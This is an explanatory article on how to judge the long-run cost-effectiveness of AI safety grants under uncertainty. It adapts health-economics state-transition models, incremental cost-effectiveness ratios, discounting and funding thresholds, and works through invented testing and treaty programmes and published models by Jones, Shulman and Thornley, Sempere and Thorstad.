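# Evaluating the long-run cost-effectiveness of AI safety interventions under uncertainty

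## What a long-horizon cost-effectiveness evaluation is

A long-horizon cost-effectiveness evaluation compares programmes by weighing their costs against benefits that would mostly arrive over centuries or longer. In AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, the benefit is usually a lower chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Supporters of such programmes argue that even a small reduction in this risk benefits everyone who would live afterwards. If they are right, nearly all of a programme's value comes too late for its funder to observe.

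Funders still have to choose which projects to support. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 grants and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A recruiting post by one of its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Suppose that grantmaker can fund only one of two proposals. Both applicants claim to make catastrophe less likely, and no experiment can show which of them does so at lower cost. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026), which reviews ways to set a funding bar for this kind of work, rates randomised trials "impossible" and natural experiments "unlikely", but considers a direct estimate of the reduction in risk feasible "with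 effort".

Most of that effort goes into building a model. Health economists have long built models for a milder form of the problem, since a drug trial may last two years while its patients live another thirty. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their price. In its 2026 manual, NICE accepts that analysts must often extrapolate past the end of the trials.

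### Following a cohort

The usual tool is a state-transition model, which divides the possible situations into states and gives the probability of moving between them in each period. Health economists mostly call it a Markov model, and it is the type they use most often, according to *Modelling epidemiological and economics processes*.

Workshop notes from Durham University contain a small example with three states: healthy, ill and dead. A thousand people start healthy. In each cycle, commonly a year, a healthy person has a 97% chance of staying healthy, a 2% chance of falling ill and a 1% chance of dying. An ill person has a 96% chance of staying ill and a 4% chance of dying, and nobody recovers. These percentages are transition probabilities, the chances of moving to another state or staying in the same one during a cycle. Death is an absorbing state, meaning nobody can leave it.

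After one cycle the model has 970 people healthy, 20 ill and 10 dead. In the next cycle, 2% of the 970 healthy people fall ill (19.4) and 96% of the 20 ill people remain ill (19.2), so 38.6 people are ill. The counts can be fractions because they are averages. The analyst then assigns a cost and a health value to each state. The health value is in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where a year in perfect health counts as 1 and a year in a worse state counts as some fraction of that. In the Durham example, a healthy year costs 40 and counts as 0.95, an ill year costs 1,000 and counts as 0.6, and the dead add nothing to either total.

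| Cycle | Healthy | Ill | Dead | Cost | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 950.0 |
| 2 | 970 | 20 | 10 | 58,800 | 933.5 |
| 3 | 940.9 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 76,236 | 917.0 |
| 10 | 760.2 | 135.4 | 104.4 | 165,803 | 803.5 |

The second row also illustrates an expected value, which is an average weighted by probability. Someone healthy now has a 97% chance of a next year worth 0.95, a 2% chance of one worth 0.6 and a 1% chance of nothing. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the products gives 0.9335, which is the cohort's 933.5 QALYs divided by a thousand. An expected value applies to one person as well as to a thousand, which is why the method can be used outside medicine.

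The hazard is the chance of dying in a cycle for those still alive when it begins. In the same table, it rises from 1% in the first cycle to 1.4% in the ninth. The transition probabilities stay the same, but the hazard rises because a larger share of the survivors are ill. The survival curve plots the share still alive over time, which falls from 100% at the start to 99% after one cycle and just under 90% after nine. Each point equals the previous one multiplied by one minus the hazard. The area under the whole curve is the expected length of life (Sonnenberg and Beck, 1993, *Markov Models in Medical Decision Making*). The same definitions apply to a civilisation, with catastrophe in place of death.

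Statisticians often state a hazard as a rate, which is easy to confuse with a probability. *An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 500 cases of illness in 10,000 person-years of observation, a rate of 0.05 a year. The probability that a healthy person falls ill within a year is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.88%. This is slightly lower than the rate because people who fall ill are no longer at risk for the rest of the year. The difference matters a good deal over long periods. A 50% risk over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.69% a year, whereas 0.5% a year would compound to only 39%.

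Even in this toy example, most of the value comes after the ten cycles that the Durham notes tabulate, in which the average person accrues 8.8 QALYs. A healthy person has a 3% chance of leaving that state in any cycle, and so stays healthy for 33.3 cycles on average. Two-thirds of those who leave fall ill rather than die, and they live another 25 cycles on average. The model gives 41.7 QALYs per person when run to the end without discounting, so a ten-year study would record about a fifth of the total.

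### The incremental ratio

To compare treatments, the analyst runs the model once for each option and divides the extra cost by the extra benefit to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER). Alarid-Escudero and colleagues calculate ICERs for treatments of an invented disease, following patients from age 25 to 100. Standard care costs $148,657 per person and yields 20.99 QALYs. Treatment B, which slows the disease, costs $248,571 in total and yields 22.48 QALYs, so each extra QALY costs about $67,000. Adding treatment A to treatment B yields another 0.87 QALYs at about $129,000 each. They exclude treatment A alone from the comparison because it costs more than B and yields fewer QALYs.

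It matters that the ratio is incremental, because a ratio means little until the analyst says what the option is being compared with. Compared directly with standard care, the combination appears to cost about $90,000 per extra QALY. A health service willing to pay $100,000 would buy it without noticing that moving from B to the combination costs well over that limit for each extra QALY. The limit is a policy choice. NICE now uses £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000.

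### From a cohort to one civilisation

In the AI safety version, a civilisation replaces the patient. It might start in a high-risk state, then move to a low-risk state or to permanent loss, which is an absorbing state. A programme's benefit comes from changing one or more of the transition probabilities.

Much of the medical practice still applies. Because the states and arrows are written down, two people who disagree about a programme can find the number on which they differ. The evaluator still needs a comparator, which here means an account of what would have happened without the programme. Testing inputs is also still useful, especially one of NICE's routine tests for the period after the data run out. NICE suggests scenarios in which a treatment's effect stops or fades, and others in which it lasts. The choice between these scenarios may change the result of a drug appraisal by a modest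 factor, but it can by itself determine the result when the claimed benefit lasts for millennia.

The patient cohort has no equivalent in a long-horizon evaluation of a civilisation. If a thousand patients each have a 1% chance of death, about ten will die, and a count far from ten would show that the 1% was wrong. Perraillon (2020), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses*, uses "variability" for chance differences in outcome among identical patients, and separates it from ignorance of the true probability. Variability averages out in a large cohort. Sonnenberg and Beck describe a group whose average member gets about 2.4 quality-adjusted cycles of life, and a single simulated patient from that group who gets 4.1. A civilisation is in the position of that single patient. Its expected value can still be calculated correctly, but nobody will ever observe a population with that average.

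No one has observed human extinction either. The tutorial's rate of 0.05 is based on 500 cases, whereas there are no past human extinctions to count, and their absence is only weak evidence about small hazards. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century if the yearly hazard were 0.1%, and a 37% chance if it were 1%. Survival is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the lower hazard, although the two hazards differ by a factor of ten.

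The lack of trials is hard to work around. Medical researchers who cannot wait for deaths measure a stand-in, such as tumour size, and NICE grades the evidence that the stand-in predicts the final outcome. The top grade requires randomised trials in which a treatment's effect on the stand-in matched its effect on the outcome, the middle grade requires a consistent association between the two, usually from observational studies, and the bottom grade requires only a biologically plausible link. An AI safety team can measure stand-ins too, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test. But no one can establish an association with an outcome that has never occurred, so the evidence linking a stand-in to existential catastrophe cannot rise above the equivalent of the bottom grade.

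Another difficulty is that the hazard changes over time. Medical models handle this fairly easily. In Sonnenberg and Beck's method, the analyst looks up the death rate for each age in a table, which exists because many people have already grown old. The hazard from AI depends on systems that nobody has built yet and on safeguards that may or may not keep up with them, and there are no records of earlier civilisations facing the same hazard from which to estimate the rates.

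The difference from health economics is large, but it is one of degree. Chan and Maaz (2024) observe in *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* that health economists often borrow values from related studies or assume them based on expert opinion. Opinion fills the gaps between measurements in a drug model, whereas it supplies nearly all the numbers that matter in a model of existential catastrophe.

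### Inputs, structure and values

An evaluator can be uncertain about several different things, and the remedies differ. Uncertainty about inputs is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure is not in dispute. Perraillon's example is an HIV treatment that multiplies the risk of getting worse by 0.509. An analyst could use that figure with some confidence if the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 0.55, but with much less if it ran from 0.2 to 0.7. The standard method for handling this uncertainty is probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst runs the model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions.

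Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which states a model should include, which transitions it should allow between them, and how it should extrapolate a curve beyond the data. Drawing more samples from the same model does not address this uncertainty. NICE asks for separate analyses under a range of plausible structures, but it also allows analysts to assign a probability to each structure and average the results.

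Averaging across models deserves suspicion in AI safety, as two hypothetical models show. In the first, the hazard stays at 1% a year forever, and civilisation can expect to last 100 years. In the second, the hazard drops immediately to one in a million a year, and civilisation can expect to last a million years. An evaluator who gives the second model a 1% probability and the first 99% gets an average of about 10,100 years. A funder who saw only that average would not know that 99% of it comes from the model the evaluator thinks is almost certainly wrong.

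Uncertainty about values concerns what should count as a benefit, and how much. Health economists have largely settled such questions by convention. NICE prescribes a "reference case", a standard set of methods under which a QALY has the same weight whoever receives it, with limited exceptions, and future costs and benefits are discounted by 3.5% a year. *Taxonomy of types of uncertainty in cost-effectiveness models*, a table from a study of NICE's cancer drug appraisals, also lists a reference case as the remedy for uncertainty about methods. No body can impose a reference case on AI safety funders, and they disagree even about whether people who do not yet exist count at all.

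A funder who gives no weight to future generations may still want to spend heavily on AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that people place on their own survival, which implies paying $100,000 a person to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the cases he models, that value alone justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk. This supports the general case for spending, but the choice between two programmes can still depend on how much weight the funder gives future generations, because a programme that protects people now may do little for the centuries after them.

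Bilcke, Beutels and colleagues (2011), in *Accounting for methodological, structural, and parameter uncertainty in decision-analytic models*, give analysts a procedure for handling several kinds of uncertainty within one model. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, argue that turning every uncertainty into a probability has a drawback. They distinguish uncertainty about what is possible, what is the case and what is desirable, and argue that one kind can often be converted into another only by making it more severe, meaning that there is less information to go on. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair can put the chance of heads at one half, while someone holding a coin of unknown bias may reasonably decline to name any figure. Much of what an AI safety evaluator has to estimate is closer to the untested coin. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty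 when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, probabilities or values.

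## Setting the question: comparator, beneficiaries, horizon and discounting

Before building a model, an evaluator has to decide what to compare the programmes with, whose welfare to count, what unit to measure it in, how many years to include, how to discount the later ones, and what result would justify a grant. Two evaluators who agree on every probability can still rank programmes differently if their choices differ.

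Two invented programmes, each costing $20 million, illustrate these choices. The testing programme would check new AI systems for dangerous behaviour before release. Its applicants claim that it would lower the absolute risk of existential catastrophe by 0.1 basis points in each of the next ten years. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. The treaty programme would prepare an international agreement to inspect the largest AI developers. Its applicants claim no effect for twenty years, while governments negotiate, and then a reduction of 0.1 basis points a year for the following twenty. The claimed reductions total 1 basis point for testing and 2 for the treaty.

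### The comparator

An evaluator can compare a programme with no grant, with its rival, or with the best use of the money outside AI safety. Even the comparison with no grant requires forecasting what others would do. If a second funder would have paid for the testing programme anyway, the first funder's $20 million achieves much less than 1 basis point. Nuño Sempere warns in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that two funders who like the same project may each hold back, hoping the other will pay.

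Programmes also affect each other's value. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* illustrates this with a made-up example about engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious outbreak and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. One measure halves the first chance and another halves the second. Either alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other then removes only a further quarter of a point. A funder who might buy both programmes should therefore value the second assuming the first is in place.

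### Beneficiaries and units

The narrowest common choice of beneficiaries is people now alive. This choice avoids assumptions about people who may never exist, and it matches how governments usually justify safety spending. The widest choice gives every future generation equal weight. Its supporters argue that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they are born. Shulman and Thornley object that this view goes too far as a basis for public policy, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on present people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

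Whether to count later generations matters most for programmes that do little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save a tiny share of the present population, so a funder who counts only present people would hardly value it, while one who counts later generations might rank it near the top.

Counting only present people does not always favour caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures their welfare in QALYs and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports almost the opposite from another economic model, in which a typical person would spend massively on safety and would in some cases prefer not to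 develop transformative AI at all. An evaluator who counts only the living must therefore also count what those people would lose if a programme delayed useful technology, as the treaty programme might well do.

The basis point is a convenient unit for comparing AI safety programmes with each other, since funders can use it without agreeing on what the future is worth. It has to refer to absolute risk, because a 10% relative cut is 10 basis points if the risk is 1% but 100 if the risk is 10%. Some evaluators count research-years instead, but they must still convert these into risk eventually.

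Basis points are less useful for comparisons with other causes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many programmes can influence the long-term future without changing existential risk, and bed nets mainly affect people alive today. To compare such programmes, the evaluator needs lives, QALYs or money. With about 8 billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk equals about 800,000 expected deaths.

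### Jones's model of people now alive

Economists usually convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life. The newsletter Platypus Economics illustrates this with 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure US agencies use. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, so at $1.2 million per life they are well worth the cost by this measure.

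Jones applies the same figure to AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety during a single period, ten years long in the baseline. At the end of it humanity either goes extinct or carries on. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar gives up as much welfare in consumption as it gains in survival:

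u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

Here u′(c) is the welfare from a little more consumption, δ(x) is the extinction risk after spending x on safety, V is the welfare from the rest of life, and β discounts V to the present. Rearranging gives the share of income to spend, s:

s / (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk) × (risk) × (value of life ÷ yearly consumption)

The elasticity is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and values life at 180 times yearly consumption, which gives 1.8%.

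The full model allows for diminishing returns. Some of the risk is beyond the reach of any spending, and each further year of GDP removes a constant fraction of what remains of the rest:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (sets α) | 50% | 0–99% |
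| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%, and letting spending remove only a fifth of the risk lowers it to 5.9%. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%.

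Jones then runs the model 10 million times with inputs drawn evenly from the ranges in the table. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is best in 65.1% of the runs, spending nothing is best in 33.1%, and an amount in between is best in under 2%. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP across all runs. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, and he had no data from which to estimate the most important one, the effectiveness of spending. By his approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about $3 of expected benefit. If spending were five times less effective, that benefit would fall below $1 and the best amount would be zero.

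The baseline result also fails a simple cost-benefit check. The recommended plan, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, costs each American about 1.6 years of GDP per head, or $134,000 at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or a quarter of the plan's cost. The equations measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption, and this mismatch appears to be the cause. Measuring both in years cuts the return on the first dollar from about $3 to about 30 cents, so the best baseline spending is zero. After this correction, some spending is optimal in roughly one simulation in six, compared with two in three in the original.

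This does not refute the case for spending, but it makes that case depend more on how effective the spending is. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so under the baseline assumptions, reducing the risk by one basis point costs about $1.2 trillion. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $330 billion to the 330 million people in the United States. Any programme that can achieve it for less than $330 billion passes Jones's test.

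The value of life is also open to dispute. Gans reports in *I think we will be ok* that the economist Judy Chevalier, discussing the paper at a conference, inferred a value of only about $750,000 from what society spends on asteroid defence. That value would lower the $330 billion to about $25 billion.

Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Platypus Economics notes that he wrote the paper before the move.

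### The government test and the global health objection

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones, with simpler arithmetic and more optimism about how much spending can reduce risk. They propose a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such an event, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 79% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

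Their estimate of effectiveness is also a judgement. They defend it by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like this one, which they consider a low bar. The estimate implies a price of $40 billion per basis point, a thirtieth of the price in Jones's baseline, and it accounts for most of the difference between a clear pass and a clear fail.

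For a donor who can spend abroad, global health is a stronger comparator than American road safety. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post about Jones's paper, pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life Jones uses, so the same money would save far more lives through global health, and with much less uncertainty. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, whose cost-benefit analyses count their own citizens and use official values of life.

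The objection is right about the $10 million, which measures what Americans would pay for safety rather than the lowest cost of saving a life. But a fair comparison has to count foreign lives on both sides. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each, which is still 16 times the $5,000 it costs to save a life through global health. An AI safety programme would match that $5,000 if it reduced extinction risk by one basis point for $4 billion, because that reduction would save 800,000 lives in expectation. The testing programme's claimed price is $20 million per basis point, or $25 per life. If it achieved even 1% of the claimed reduction for the same money, it would cost $2,500 per life, less than global health, without counting anyone in the future. A funder should therefore examine that claim before arguing about future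 generations.

### The horizon

A horizon consists of two periods, the years in which a programme can change the risk and the years in which its beneficiaries live. Jones counts a decade of risk and the remaining lifetimes of present people. Laura Duffy's evaluation of AI safety work uses a horizon of 120 to 180 years. Other evaluations set no limit and may also assume that the future grows more valuable with time.

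A short horizon keeps the evaluation close to what anyone can forecast, but the cut-off alone can decide the result. If only risk reductions within the first 20 years count, the testing programme keeps its full basis point and the treaty programme gets nothing, although the treaty's claimed total is twice as large. A long horizon avoids this problem, but most of the benefit then depends on guesses about a period for which there is no evidence. It makes sense to report at least one short and one long horizon and apply both to every programme.

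Programmes in other causes need the long horizon too. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examine the common argument that extinction is in a class of its own because humanity would recover from anything less. They grant that all future lives count equally and ask whether the population would in fact recover. Their answer depends on what determines how many children people have:

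- If the limit is natural resources, as Thomas Malthus thought, survivors have more land and income each, raise larger families, and return to the old population.
- If social norms about family size decide the matter, a catastrophe that kills half the population leaves it half as large for as long as those norms last.
- In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic account of fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages and makes time spent on children more costly. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one for shocks above about 13%.

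If governments have already spread their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good for present people, a donor who cares about all generations should rank programmes by the percentage of lives lost in the long run divided by the percentage lost immediately. For extinction, this ratio is 1. It is also 1 for a war that kills half the population and destroys half the buildings and machines, because wages and wealth per person stay the same and families have no reason to grow.

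Alexandrie and Eden then estimate the cost of a programme that permanently enlarges the population. It spends $5,000 on bed nets to save one life and adds $40,000 of capital, the world's average stock per person. If the future holds 10²⁴ people, $100 spent this way adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives, more than a thousand times an earlier estimate for spending on biosecurity. They warn against taking this result literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold forever.

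The caution is justified because a population that fills its available resources, on Earth or elsewhere, would eventually erase the effect of a few extra people today. The assumption about governments is also doubtful. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments badly underspend on preventing catastrophes, which would leave cheaper opportunities in that area. A forum summary of the later book chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, adds that actual spending on pandemics, for example, reduces both mild and extreme outbreaks, so no one can buy protection against only one size of catastrophe. Even so, an evaluator who credits an AI safety programme with benefits over millennia, but a health programme only with the deaths it prevents this decade, has to explain why the health programme's effects fade.

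### Discounting

Under a constant discount rate r, a benefit t years away gets a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t. If a civilisation faces a constant yearly hazard h, its chance of surviving until then is (1 − h)^t. The weight and the survival chance are equal when h = r/(1 + r), so discounting at 3% has the same effect on the total as adding a hazard of 2.9% a year. At that rate, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 5% of its weight, and one 1,000 years away keeps about one part in seven trillion. A benefit that recurred every year forever would count as much as 33 years of the same benefit undiscounted, and nearly all of that value would come from the first century.

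Whether such a rate is reasonable depends on the reasons for it. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance for UK government appraisals, divides its standard 3.5% rate into three parts. The largest, 2%, is included because people are expected to be richer in the future and so gain less from an extra pound. An extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, so the Treasury drops this part for health, leaving 1.5%.

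Another 0.5% is pure time preference, which discounts later welfare simply because it is later. CETEx's submission to a review of the Treasury's rate recommends setting it to zero because any higher value favours present generations in a way that is hard to justify morally. The Treasury asks for a second calculation without pure time preference when a project runs past 50 years. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the independent report that followed, would keep 0.5% as the value best supported by evidence and expert opinion, and discuss fairness between generations separately. The choice between zero and 0.5% hardly matters over a few decades, but at 0.5% a life in 1,000 years has less than 1% of the weight of a life today.

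The remaining 1% is an allowance for catastrophic risk. An evaluator can discount for the chance of extinction while giving every generation equal weight, because this discount reflects only the possibility that a benefit may never arrive. But a state-transition model already includes that chance through its absorbing state, so an evaluator who also puts it in the discount rate counts it twice. At a 1% yearly hazard, a benefit a century away has a weight of 37%, and discounting by a further 1% a year would reduce that to 14%.

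Another reason to keep catastrophe out of the discount rate is that a rate treats the risk as fixed, whereas an AI safety programme aims to change it. Freeman and Groom find that the Treasury's 1% mixes existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They recommend keeping the 1% for ordinary projects but reinterpreting it as a premium for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. Their standard rate is 3%, which the Treasury has said it will adopt, according to WDEZ. For projects that are mainly useful in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend 1.5%. Beyond 125 years, they would replace the schedule of rates with an explicit analysis of welfare, because small errors in the rate compound.

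This illustrative calculation discounts each year's claimed reduction at a constant rate. Changing that rate from 3% to 1.5% reverses the ranking of the two invented programmes.

| Discount rate | Testing (basis points) | Treaty (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5% | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| 3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3.5% | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The most defensible starting point is to discount lives at zero, include the hazard in the model, and run a separate analysis at 0.5% for funders who accept pure time preference. Later monetary costs still need an ordinary discount rate.

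### What result would justify a grant

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* separates three things funders can mean by the value of a basis point of existential risk reduction. The first is what saving the world would be worth, which gives enormous sums. The second is the price at which existential risk work is as cost-effective as the best global health charities. The third is the lowest price at which the funder's budget can buy risk reduction. Sempere illustrates the difference between value and price with headphones. He values a good pair at $6,000 or more but would not pay that, because excellent ones cost less than $500. The global health comparison helps a donor choose between causes, but a donor choosing among AI safety programmes needs the lowest available price.

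Much of the confusion in earlier thresholds comes from mixing up comparators. Sempere lists figures from about $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point. The $20 billion figure from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) seems to have been a bar for beating global health. A funder who used it to choose among AI safety programmes would accept nearly any of them.

Sempere proposes three bars of his own. The most demanding, about $5.4 million per basis point, assumes that the whole field spends its $3–15 billion and removes the entire 7–30% risk. Anything cheaper deserves enthusiastic funding. The weakest, about $3 billion per basis point, is based on an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for decades and takes the risk from 100% to zero. Any programme that costs more should be rejected. Both bars rest on rough guesses, and the estimate of available money is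 old because Sempere did the work some years before publishing it in 2026.

The middle bar is the price of ordinary technical safety research. Sempere divides the cost of the AI safety community so far by the risk it may have removed, which he puts at between 0.01% and 2%. The median is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion, because in some simulations the community removes almost no risk and the cost per basis point is enormous. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should average basis points per dollar instead of using either figure. Sempere's mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars is equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point.

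| Price or value | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| Cost in Jones's baseline | 1.2 trillion |
| Value to Americans at $10 million a life | 330 billion |
| Cost of Shulman and Thornley's package | 40 billion |
| Price that matches global health at $5,000 a life | 4 billion |
| Sempere's weakest bar | 3 billion |
| Safety research, median price | 27 million |
| Testing programme (illustrative claim) | 20 million |
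| Treaty programme (illustrative claim) | 10 million |
| Safety research, from mean basis points per dollar | 7.4 million |
| Sempere's most demanding bar | 5.4 million |

The rows do not all measure quite the same thing, since Shulman and Thornley include catastrophes that humanity would survive, but the figures differ so much that this hardly affects their order. Both invented programmes beat the median price of safety research but not the expected-value price, so a funder should choose which statistic to use before seeing the results.

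### Common errors

Some mistakes at this stage are simple unit errors. Sempere's review quotes default figures from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, of a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8–20 billion, and converts them to $1.6–4 million per basis point. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point. This correction changes the result from passing Sempere's most demanding threshold to failing his middle one.

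Others concern what the risk figure covers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises evaluators who use cumulative risk instead of the risk in a particular period, ignore background risk, or neglect how populations change. The first two mistakes are easy to make with the testing programme's claim. The programme would lower the risk for ten years, and a civilisation it saved would still face every later hazard, so recording a permanent 1-basis-point gain in humanity's chance of surviving would overstate the programme's benefit.

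The largest distortions come from applying different rules to rival programmes. If the testing team counts only people now alive and the treaty team counts 10²⁴ future people, the first would value a basis point at 800,000 lives and the second at 10²⁰. The second value is more than a hundred trillion times the first only because the teams counted different people. This often happens less visibly, when applicants submit analyses with different horizons and a funder who ranks the totals rewards whichever team looked furthest ahead. The funder can prevent this by setting the beneficiaries, horizon and discount rate in the call for proposals and recalculating every application on those terms.

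## Building the model of states and transitions

Once a funder has decided whom to count, how far ahead to look and how to discount, the evaluator needs a model that turns a change in risk into a change in the expected value of the future. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) starts from a model with a single hazard, developed by the philosopher Toby Ord and by Adamczewski (2017) in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Thorstad uses it to test the common assumption that reducing the danger to humanity is more valuable when the danger is greater.

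### A single hazard

Suppose every century is worth the same amount, v, if humanity survives it. Each century carries the same chance of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

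Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r. Every term in the sum contains that factor once, so the new total is v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r. Subtracting the old total leaves

value of the programme = fv

The gain does not depend on the risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's value.

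The programme prevents extinction with probability fr. When it does, humanity gains this century and everything after it, which is worth v/r. Cutting the risk by a tenth has a 2% chance of saving a future worth five centuries if r is 20%, and a 0.2% chance of saving one worth fifty centuries if r is 2%. A higher risk makes the programme more likely to prevent extinction, but in this model it also means that humanity will probably die out sooner afterwards. The two effects cancel exactly, so the programme's value does not depend on r.

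An absolute reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one basis point of risk this century is worth 0.0001v/r, which is 18 days of civilisation at a risk of 20% a century and five years at 0.2%. The basis point is still a fair unit for comparing programmes that act on the same risk at the same time. But it has no fixed value to a funder who counts future generations, because its value depends on later risks.

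All this follows from holding the risk constant forever, an assumption that *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes.

### Adding a perilous period

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself before it learns to control them, and that those which get through this stage may become fairly safe. Thorstad represents the idea with N perilous centuries at risk r, followed by a permanent lower risk q. The future is then worth

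V = v[(1 − r) + … + (1 − r)^N] + (1 − r)^N × V_safe, where V_safe = v(1 − q)/q

and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first term is the gain within the perilous period, which cannot exceed fv. The second term can be far larger. It is the chance that the programme prevents extinction this century (fr), times the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, times the value of the secure future. Thorstad calculates the total, measured in centuries like the present one, for a one-tenth cut in this century's risk when the perilous risk is 20% a century.

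| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 16 there, as the table does, and 160 belongs to 0.01%.)

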